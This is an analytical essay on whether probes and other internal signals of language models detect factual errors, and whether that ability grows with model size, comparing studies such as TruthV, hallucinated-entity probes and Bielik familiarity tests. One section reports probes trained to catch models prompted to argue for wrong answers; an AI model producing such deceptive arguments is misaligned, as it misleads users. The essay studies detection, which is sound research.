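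An AUROC of just 0.51 counts as a pass, and a probe with no information would pass about half the time, so failing on all six topics suggests that Llama 2 7B's activations reversed under negation. The choice of layer may have contributed. Bao and colleagues picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart, but in Llama 2 7B this separation had a clear peak only for Spanish words. They used layers 12 and 13 for the model's two versions, while SAPLMA worked best on this model at layer 16. Probes in early layers tend to get negated statements backwards in other models too.

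These models also differ in more than size. Llama 3.1 8B did as well as Llama 2 13B and much better than Llama 2 7B, which is almost the same size. The researchers likewise tie consistency to capability rather than parameter count.

They also tried probes on models' own answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a probe on simple template statements and applied it to answers sampled from the model on TriviaQA, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. This suggests that a probe trained on template statements can detect some of a model's own errors but misses most of them.

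### Choosing among answers

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, read a different part of the model. Each layer contains a network that adds up thousands of stored vectors, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the text. Their method, TruthV, has three steps:

1. Attach each candidate answer to the question and record every weight at the last token.
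2. Use 30 labelled questions to find the 0.1% of vectors whose weight is most often highest for the correct answer.
3. On a new question, let each of these vectors vote for the answer that gives it the highest weight.

The table gives the average accuracy on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, followed by accuracy on TruthfulQA alone. The last column gives the average accuracy from picking the answer with the highest probability.

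| Model | TruthV, ten sets | TruthV, TruthfulQA | Most probable answer, ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70.3% | 69.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 79.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.0% | 70.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.2% | 70.4% | 44.2% |

The larger model has the higher average in both families, and TruthV gains more from the increase in size than the simple baseline does. But most of the ten test sets cover common sense, reading or reasoning rather than facts. On TruthfulQA, the closest to factuality detection, nearly doubling Llama 2's size barely improved the result. The smallest Gemma also matched the largest Llama, as did Qwen3-4B with 70.3%, so a model's size alone is not enough to predict how well it will do here.

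The task is also easier than flagging errors. On a set of two-choice questions, the weight of the best single vector was usually higher for the right answer than for the wrong one, but its overall level varied so much from question to question that no single cut-off separated right answers from wrong ones. A user checking only one answer needs such a cut-off because they have no other answer to compare it with.

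### Invented names and dates

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the errors that matter in use by looking for invented names, dates and references in models' long, detailed replies. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, labelled each item as supported or not. A probe scored every token as the model produced it, and each item took the highest score among its tokens.

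They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe and of the best of three uncertainty measures that need no training. Two of these measures use token probabilities, and the third samples several continuations and checks how much their meanings vary. LongFact is a set of requests for detailed factual answers, HealthBench contains medical conversations, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

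| Test | Probe, 8B | Probe, 70B | Best uncertainty measure, 8B | Best uncertainty measure, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.760 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.665 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.842 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.852 | 0.793 |

The probe does better on the 70B model in all four tests, but by only 0.01 to 0.03. The TriviaQA gap is about three times its standard error by the Hanley-McNeil formula. The gap on MATH could easily be due to chance, because each model answered only 500 problems.

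The high TriviaQA scores are partly due to the choice of questions. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which is nearly the opposite of Servedio and colleagues' rule. A probe that only detected whether a question was easy would do very well on such a set.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a more powerful probe, which adds small adjustable matrices to the model's layers. On LongFact, at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of the supported items, this probe caught 68% of the invented ones on the 8B model and 72% on the 70B. They considered that too unreliable for practical use. Errors in the labels may lower all these scores. When they planted 904 errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

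Another experiment by Obeso and colleagues helps explain why the gain from 8B to 70B is so small. They tested probes on five models, using text from all five. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, but every probe did worse on text from larger models. These two effects work against each other when a large model's probe checks that model's own text. Probes on larger models may do better partly because their adjustable matrices have more parameters.

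### Lies are a different target

Some of the steepest reported increases in probe accuracy with model size come from studies of deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had four sizes of Qwen 2.5 argue for either right or wrong answers to MMLU questions, then trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes performed at chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and were 70% to 80% accurate on models with 7 billion parameters or more. Accuracy exceeded 90% on a 7-billion-parameter version with extra training in reasoning.

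When a model is instructed to argue for a wrong answer but has the information that another answer is correct, its activations can reflect the conflict between the two. There is no such conflict when a model gets a date wrong because it never learned the date. Larger models have learned more of the right answers, so lies could become easier to detect with size while honest mistakes do not. The same reasoning applies to the trend that Cooney found across 31 models.

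Even as evidence about deception, the trend may partly reflect how well the models followed instructions. An evaluator judged 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the 14B model's. Boxo and colleagues filtered the arguments, but small models may still have supplied less clear examples. The researchers acknowledge that prompted arguments may not capture real deception.

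### Probing compared with asking

A probe is useful only if it finds errors that the model would not reveal when asked. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared asking with probing on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They asked a model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and probed it by training a linear classifier on its final layer. The tests were yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and crowdsourced true and false claims (CREAK).

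| Accuracy | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, asking | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, probing | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, asking | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probing | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

Probing was more accurate every time, but Liu, Casper and colleagues traced much of its advantage to better calibration. In many of the disagreements, the model was confident in a wrong answer, while the probe only slightly favoured the right one. Except on CREAK, it was rare for the probe to be confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Such cases would best support the idea that a model represents the truth internally but outputs something else.

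The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had learned from many labelled examples and the models had seen none. After the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on question-and-answer pairs, asking it directly was more accurate than probing the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore come from training on labelled examples. That doesn't explain all of it, since averaging the outputs of the two methods raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%, which could not happen if both made the same mistakes.

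Probing's advantage over asking was greater on the larger model for two of the three datasets, growing from 2.7 points to 4.5 on SciQ and from 12.4 to 20.6 on CREAK. It shrank from 1.1 to 0.7 on BoolQ, as one might expect if models become better at answering when asked. The CREAK results are weak evidence about the effect of size because asking was only about as accurate as guessing on both models, and the researchers think a better prompt probably exists.

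The long-answer study also favors probes on larger models. Between 8B and 70B, the linear probe's lead over the best uncertainty measure grew from 0.09 to 0.15 on LongFact, and on TriviaQA the probe went from slightly behind to 0.11 ahead. This was mostly because the uncertainty measures did worse on the 70B model. The two models come from different releases, so differences in training may explain the drop. None of these measures uses the model's own judgment of whether an answer is true, which is the signal that improved with size in the base models of 2022. The evidence gives no reason to think that probes lose their advantage by 70 billion parameters, but a fair test would have to compare them with P(True) on the same answers, across several sizes of one model family.

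### Why scores might rise

Probe scores generally seem to rise with model size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested 20 base models from five families on six tasks, and error fell with size for every combination of task and family. The six tasks are not independent evidence because they share the same models, but if size had no effect, all five families would improve by chance only one time in 32. The result concerns safety probes in general rather than factuality, and it does not show what causes the improvement.

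Marks and Tegmark favour the explanation that small models represent surface features of a text, while larger ones also represent abstract properties such as truth. The best evidence for this comes from tests where missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the results. The 13B model had the relevant information about both kinds of number statement, since it separated true from false in each, but it did so in opposite directions for the two kinds. Bao and colleagues used the same facts for training and testing and changed only whether the statements were negated.

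A second possibility is that larger models store more facts, so their activations contain more information for a probe to use. A probe cannot detect whether thallium has the symbol Tl if nothing in the activations depends on the answer. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured factual recall in 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that it rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. Greater knowledge is a natural explanation for the long-answer results, where probes on larger models did better whichever model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the knowledge needed to verify some of what larger ones write. Greater knowledge could also explain much of the TruthV trend, because picking the most probable answer improved with size too.

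The third possibility, which has little to do with truth, is that larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a linear probe more weights to adjust. Boxo and colleagues name vector length as a key factor in their results. With 400 examples and vectors of several thousand numbers, a linear probe can usually separate the training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. But a probe fitted to random labels fails on new examples, so length alone cannot raise a test score.

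Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, which left the vectors as long as before, and training probes on statements about animals. The AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. Length is also less likely to produce misleading results with mass-mean probes, because they only subtract one average from another. Once a model represents truth, longer vectors might still help a probe separate it from other features.

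Mixture-of-experts models can help distinguish these explanations, because adding experts increases the number of parameters without lengthening the activation vectors. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that probes on these models performed as well as probes on an ordinary model whose size was between the number of parameters used per token and the total number, but closer to the total. In *Predictable Confabulations*, factual recall also followed the total number of parameters. Both results fit the knowledge explanation better than the one based on vector length.

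I think these explanations are compatible, since a larger model can both know more and represent what it knows more clearly.

Researchers could separate them by keeping only facts that both a small and a large model state correctly when asked, and by compressing the large model's activations to the same length as the small model's. If the large model's probe still did better, the likely reason would be that the large model represents truth more clearly.

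### Who can run a probe

A probe uses a model's activations, which researchers can compute only if they have the model's weights (the values of its parameters). Outsiders can therefore probe only models whose developers publish the weights. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* cites this restriction as the limit on its range of model sizes. A company can probe its own closed models, but outsiders cannot check the results.

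Marks and Tegmark, Bao and colleagues, and Obeso and colleagues all tested no models larger than 70 billion parameters, although Llama 3.1 is available with 405 billion. Bao and colleagues cite limited computing resources. They had to compress the 70B models to fit them on three graphics processors, and storing the activations for all their experiments would have taken about a terabyte. They point out that their claim that highly capable models have a consistent truth direction remains untested on models like GPT-4.

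Outsiders can still check a closed model's text by running it through an open model and probing that model. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tests this approach with what it calls a surrogate model. In experiments by Obeso and colleagues, probes typically scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their usual performance when checking another model's text. This method detects factual errors, but it doesn't show whether the closed model's own activations contain a signal. It would probably work worst on the most capable closed models, because every probe did worse on text from larger models.

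## Can a model tell before answering whether it knows?

A warning saves the most computation if it comes before the model has written anything, because software can then look up the answer or pass the question on without generating a reply it will discard. Most of the signals described so far apply to text that already exists, but some researchers have tried to predict from the question alone whether the answer will be right. When Tamoyan and colleagues did this with Pythia, the AUROC hardly changed between 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Other studies report that prediction improves with size, but their signals may partly detect how hard a question is or how famous its subject is.

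### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues tried having the model state P(IK), its probability of answering correctly, as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains. They instead added an extra output to the model, which converts the activations at the question's last token into a single number. They trained it in three steps:

1. They gave the model a question from TriviaQA, preceded by ten solved examples, and sampled 30 answers.
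2. They compared each answer with the reference. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
3. They adjusted the new output and all of the model's own weights to fit these labels.

If a share s of the answers to a question is right and the model predicts p, the average training loss on that question is

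−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p).

This is smallest when p = s, so training pushes the prediction for this question towards 20/30, or about 0.67.

The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. A question counted as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right. LAMBADA asks for the missing last word of a passage, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The last column gives the results when the training questions also included arithmetic, LAMBADA and programming.

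| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The model trained only on trivia scored higher on arithmetic than on trivia. The arithmetic test ranges from "What is 4 plus 9?" to "What is 423 times 740?", so a model could probably use the size of the numbers to predict which problems it would get wrong. On the other tasks, the trivia-trained version did much worse than the version trained on all four. Its probabilities were also poorly calibrated outside trivia, and on LAMBADA they were uniformly too low.

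When Kadavath and colleagues trained all four model sizes on trivia alone, AUROC generally rose with size on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions. They tested only the 52B model on GSM8K because the problems were too hard for the smaller ones. This is the best early evidence that larger models predict their own success better, but it comes from one model family. Because training changed the whole model, the larger models may have scored higher simply because they learn any classification task better.

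P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, so it reflects more than the topic of a question. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52B model had a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although training had never included such articles. On GSM8K, hints that led to the right answer raised P(IK) more than hints that led to a wrong one, and hints written for a different problem lowered it.

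### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects more than the general difficulty of questions by comparing the two 12-billion-parameter models described earlier on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A was trained on the high-quality collection, and model B on that collection and lower-quality web pages.

Model A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B averaged 0.409 on the first set and 0.477 on the second. Each model gave higher values to the questions it could answer itself. General difficulty cannot explain this, but the differences were only about 0.06.

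They also trained each model to predict whether the other would answer correctly. The predictors trained from A and from B both reached an AUROC of 0.863 on A's answers. On B's answers, the predictor trained from B reached 0.872 and the one trained from A reached 0.846. A model can therefore learn to predict another model's errors almost as well as its own, so most of the signal doesn't seem to be specific to one model.

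The training text may explain why only B had an advantage on its own answers. B was trained on all of A's training text, so it had a basis for learning which facts A would have picked up. A was never trained on the web pages that B learned other facts from.

If P(IK) mainly measures question difficulty, a rise in AUROC with model size could mean that larger models are better at recognising hard questions without being better at recognising gaps in their own knowledge.

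### What a probe adds to the question's text

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared a question-only probe with a classifier that had no access to the model. The probe is a mass-mean probe, like Marks and Tegmark's, but they fitted it to questions the model got right or wrong. They trained the classifier on the same labels, using only a numerical summary of each question's text computed by a separate OpenAI model.

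They trained both on TriviaQA and tested them on other trivia questions and on new topics: the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities are in, and Olympic gold medals. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Text only, trivia | Probe, trivia | Probe, birth years | Probe, cities | Probe, medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 |
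| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for every model except the 70B. For familiar kinds of question, the wording alone is evidently enough to predict fairly well whether the model will answer correctly. On the new topics, the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons, often by more than 0.1. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that the text lacks.

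I think the evidence shows only that the probe uses something that transfers better than wording. That could be a property such as fame, which would predict the errors of many models. A second language model, as in the experiment with A and B, is a stricter control than a text classifier.

They also report that the signal is strongest and most consistent in the 70B model. Its probe had the highest AUROC on trivia and medals and tied with Mistral 7B's on cities, but came fifth of six on birth years. Its average AUROC over the three new topics was 0.786, compared with 0.762 for Mistral 7B, which has a tenth of the parameters. The larger model's probe did better in six of eight comparisons between the Llama 8B and 70B and between the Qwen 7B and the 32B model built on Qwen. Those pairs differ in training as well as size, and the researchers tested only one 70B model, so they could not check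 whether another model of that size would give the same result.

Probes trained on trivia failed to transfer to GSM8K at every model size. None scored above 0.601, and the 70B model's probe scored 0.499, which is no better than guessing. Kadavath and colleagues had reached only 0.624 in the same transfer. Whether a model solves a multi-step problem may depend on slips it makes while working, which could not be detected before it starts answering.

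The confidence the models stated before answering was less informative than the probe on every factual topic. For Llama 8B, it was no better than guessing on any of them. On simple sums, however, the 70B model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for its probe.

Individual questions suggest that the probe may be detecting how familiar a name is. Of the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. A. A. Milne, also a familiar name, had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong. The model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

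### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of familiarity inside Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature is active when it contributes to the sum.

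The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the rest. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse.

Some features worked for all four kinds of name. In the 2B model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers, where many truth probes also work best.

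Ferrando and colleagues also changed the model's activations and weights, which most probing studies do not do. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which declined to answer some of them without any changes. When they added the "unknown" feature to the activations, it declined almost every time. When they altered the weights to stop the model producing that feature, it declined much less often. Adding the "known" feature could make it invent facts about a nonexistent player. The model therefore uses this information, at least in whether it answers or declines. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B, so this work is not evidence that the mechanism strengthens with size.

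Recognising a name did not guarantee a right answer, so Ferrando and colleagues searched for other features that could predict one. This time they looked at the end of the prompt, and only at questions that a model had tried to answer. In a chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. That feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

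### Familiarity and reliability in one family

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and correct answers on the same names across four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The study used chat versions with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The 7B model is a special case because its developers pruned a larger Bielik model (removed parts of it) and then trained what remained to imitate a larger model.

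The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish, such as "Roman Lewandowicz". The prompt for a person, written in Polish, was "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer.

Besides a linear probe, he tested two measures of how widely activity spreads across the neurons of a layer. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is

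pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²,

and the two measures are

IPR = Σ pᵢ² and S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.25 if four neurons share it equally. The entropy S rises as activity spreads over more neurons. The hypothesis was that recalling a fact would concentrate activity and inventing one would spread it over many neurons. Neither measure needs labelled examples, though Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer and the better measure for each model.

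He sampled five answers from each model for every famous athlete, and Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, graded them. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. Under strict grading, an answer failed if it contained any factual error or was cut off at the length limit. Under lenient grading, an answer could omit facts or be cut off, but it still failed if it invented major achievements. The table shows the results for athletes.

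| | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B (pruned) | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous or invented, AUROC of spread | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.972 |
| Famous or invented, AUROC of probe | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Fully correct, strict (of 42) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Fully correct, lenient (of 42) | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |

In all four groups of names and at every model size, the spread of activity distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Even so, the smallest model did not get a single athlete fully right under strict grading. It typically identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

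Two checks make the familiarity result convincing. With only 84 names, searching many layers for the best score can produce a high score by chance, so Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the whole search. The best score on shuffled labels averaged about 0.65 and exceeded 0.70 to 0.74 only one time in twenty. The real scores are far higher. He also chose the layer using half of the athletes and tested it on the other half, where the spread of activity still scored 0.93 to 0.97.

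Invented names might also be unusual inputs for a model. Spread separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, so the activations reflect something about the invented names. But spread also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or above, and none of those names were invented.

Familiarity may still improve with model size even though the AUROC stayed flat, because the test was easy. The 1.5B model already distinguished Poland's most famous athletes from nonexistent people so well that a larger model had almost no room to improve. A test with names of every degree of fame might reveal a trend. In a smaller comparison on the same Polish names, the average AUROC of spread rose from 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B to 0.91 for Gemma-4-12B, but a probe that separated famous from obscure names scored 0.94 on both.

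The rise in correct answers is too large to be explained by the choice of athletes, and it appears under both kinds of grading. Exactly how it varies with model size is less certain, because models from a single developer did all the grading and the pruned 7B model differs from the others in more than size.

### Right and wrong answers about familiar names

Brzezinka then tried to separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. Using the lenient grades, he ran the test three times for each model, counting an athlete as correctly described if all five answers were right, at least four were, or at least three were. In four of these twelve tests, one group had fewer than eight athletes.

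Results for the other eight were inconsistent. For the 1.5B model, with 23 athletes wrong and 19 correct, the probe scored 0.584, lower than its score on shuffled labels. For the 11B model, with nine wrong and 33 correct, the probe scored 0.929, while spread scored 0.681. Brzezinka calls the 11B result suggestive, not established. It could mean that a signal for correctness appears in larger models, but a search through about 50 layers with 42 athletes can easily produce a high score by chance.

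He also tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Unlike the other measures, it can only be used after the model has answered. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.872 on the 11B model, and Brzezinka concludes that it succeeds where spread fails. However, this score covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. The 11B model got 19 famous athletes fully right. If it got none of the others right, the wrong group consists of 23 famous athletes and 84 obscure or invented ones. A detector that recognised only fame would rank the 19 above the 84 and tie them with the 23, for an AUROC of

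(84 + 23/2) / 107 = 0.89.

That is higher than 0.872, so the result does not show that semantic entropy can separate right from wrong answers about people the model recognizes.

The same arithmetic could make a detector's measured performance change with model capability even if its signal stays the same. Suppose half of a test's questions concern famous subjects and half concern obscure ones, and a detector tells the two apart perfectly in every model but has no other information. The table shows how well it would predict which answers are correct in four invented models.

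| Accuracy on famous subjects | Accuracy on obscure subjects | AUROC for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.81 |

The AUROC rises at first because models learn the facts about famous subjects, so a subject's fame better predicts whether the model will answer correctly. It falls again once models also learn about obscure subjects. Self-knowledge would therefore appear to improve with capability in a study of the first three models and to decline in a study of the last two. I suspect this explains some of the disagreement between studies of question-only signals. Researchers could check by reporting the AUROC separately for groups of subjects with similar fame.

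### Knowing and declining to answer

The Bielik models almost never acted on the familiarity signal. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes, five for each of 126 names from each of four models, and had another Claude model sort them into assertions, refusals and hedged replies. There was one hedged reply and two refusals, both from the 11B model, one about an obscure athlete and the other about an invented one. Two refusals in that model's 630 answers are too few to show that larger models decline more often.

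The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B, given the same prompts, still declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and only seven of the famous ones. Gemma-4-E4B did not decline all five times for any athlete. These counts are approximate because Brzezinka found the refusals by searching for set phrases, a method that had proved unreliable on Bielik. Bielik-11B is close in size to Gemma-4-12B and its activations separated the names at least as well, so the difference in behaviour probably comes from training.

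### Predicting success on programming tasks

Outsiders have to ask a closed model for a prediction. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They showed each model 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked for the probability that it would solve each one. In a separate prompt, they had it attempt the task, and they tested whether its program worked. They switched off extended reasoning in models that offer it, because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before estimating.

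Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, predicting a higher success rate than it achieved. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Barkan and colleagues also ranked the models in each family by their average score on four capability tests. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better at predicting their success. Overconfidence fell with capability only in the Claude family, where AUROC also appeared to rise.

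The fall in overconfidence is weak evidence of better self-assessment because, as with Qwen3's calibration error, higher accuracy alone could produce it. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence, but most of the Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, and successive releases also differ in training, so the trend cannot be attributed to size.

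These estimates are also about success at a task, not factual truth. A model can have correct information about every function in a Python library and still write a program that fails because of one misplaced index.

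## Do the errors of larger models become harder to detect?

Comparing a signal in a small model and a large one has a complication: the two models make different errors, and the large model's may be harder to catch. This could explain why detection often improves so little with size. The argument has three steps:

1. As models grow, they stop making easy errors, such as absurd answers and mistakes about well-known facts.
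2. The errors that remain are more plausible, or concern facts at the edge of what the model has learned.
3. A detector that is worse at catching such errors will therefore catch a smaller share of a large model's errors than of a small model's.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones, and two invented models each answer 100 questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
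| Easy errors | 45 | 5 |
| Hard errors | 15 | 15 |
| Errors caught | 40.5 + 6 = 46.5 | 4.5 + 6 = 10.5 |
| Share of errors caught | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Errors missed | 13.5 | 9.5 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but its detection rate is 25 points lower for the large model. The user still meets fewer undetected errors, because the large model makes 40 fewer easy errors, four of which the detector would have missed. Whether detection has got worse therefore depends on the measure. A company deciding how far to rely on its detector needs the detection rate, while someone who acts on the answers should care more about the number of missed errors.

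If the detector also flags 10% of correct answers, it produces 4 false alarms for the small model and 8 for the large one. About 92% of the small model's flagged answers would then be actual errors, compared with only 57% of the large model's.

The user's gain also depends on the number of hard errors staying at 15. That number could rise because people may give a stronger model harder work. Seven more hard errors per 100 questions would add 4.2 missed errors, enough to cancel the gain.

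### Which errors disappear

Some kinds of error seem to decline faster than others as models get larger. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests, nearly all of which no program could satisfy as written. Some requests asked for something mathematically impossible or set contradictory requirements. Others named a software package or feature that sounds real but doesn't exist. Models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote baseless code for 84% of the impossible requests and 88% of those naming something nonexistent. For models with at least 80 billion parameters, the figures were 32% and 61%. If a user made equal numbers of both kinds of request, those naming something nonexistent would account for about half of the smaller models' failures and about two-thirds of the larger models' failures.

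Plausible errors were much harder for the models to detect. They caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but accepted a correctly spelled fictional name 94% of the time.

These results fit the first two steps of the argument, although the models came from several developers and so differ in more than size. The 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss had the same overall failure rate. Some detectors can also catch errors easily even when they sound plausible. For example, a program that looks up package names in a public registry would catch an invented name however convincing it sounded.

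*Predictable Confabulations* found a similar shift in scholarly references. The researchers asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked them with an automated service. The smallest models' errors were crude. For example, Llama 3.2 1B listed nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book with different publication years. The table shows the results for larger Llama models.

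| References | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verified | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| Unverified | 42% | 18% | 13% |
| In between | 28% | 19% | 15% |

The group in between includes real papers with a wrong author, year or journal. A check that only searched for the title would miss many of these errors. The group's share of the references that were not fully verified grew from 40% to 54%, but the number of references in it fell by almost half. The invented example is too pessimistic here because it kept the number of hard errors constant.

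*Predictable Confabulations* found that recall rises with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 79% of the variation in average quality across 16 models. The study covers only references, and one of its authors co-founded the service used to check them. The other four authors checked a sample by hand and agreed with the service 94% of the time.

The remaining errors seem to involve material that a model has barely learned. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B model, so the larger model could recall more obscure work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

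Errors about obscure topics could be easy to flag, because software can count how much has been published on a topic. In the typical model, this count had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the quality of the references. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest open model tested, the correlation was only 0.02, despite the large gap between those two topics. Obscurity would therefore have been a poor warning sign of that model's errors. The researchers attribute the low correlation to nearly all of the model's references being correct.

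### One judge, answers from several models

Keeping the judge fixed and changing which model wrote the answers tests whether the errors themselves get harder to catch. When Kadavath and colleagues did this, every judge had a higher AUROC on answers from smaller models. Since only the answers changed, the difference must come from them.

The difference in AUROC need not come from the wrong answers, because AUROC also depends on the right ones. The questions a small model gets right are mostly easy, so a judge can readily confirm those answers. This could make the small model's answers easier to sort into right and wrong even if its errors were no easier to catch.

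Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated these two possibilities. They had 14 open models, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o answer questions in mathematics, academic knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model also judged answers from all 15. For each question and answering model, the researchers picked eight answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The judge wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict.

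When the answering models were stronger, judges rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones. This is the best evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Strength means the share of questions a model solved, so the result is about capability, not size alone.

Question difficulty did not explain the pattern. Judges accepted more of the right answers on easier questions, but the share of wrong answers they rejected did not vary consistently with difficulty. This suggests that strong models' mistakes are less obvious, and not just that the questions they get wrong are harder.

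A judge can therefore help a weak model more than a strong one. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, the accuracy gap between the two models shrank by about three-quarters.

Probes show the same effect, since every probe that Obeso and colleagues tested did worse on text from larger models.

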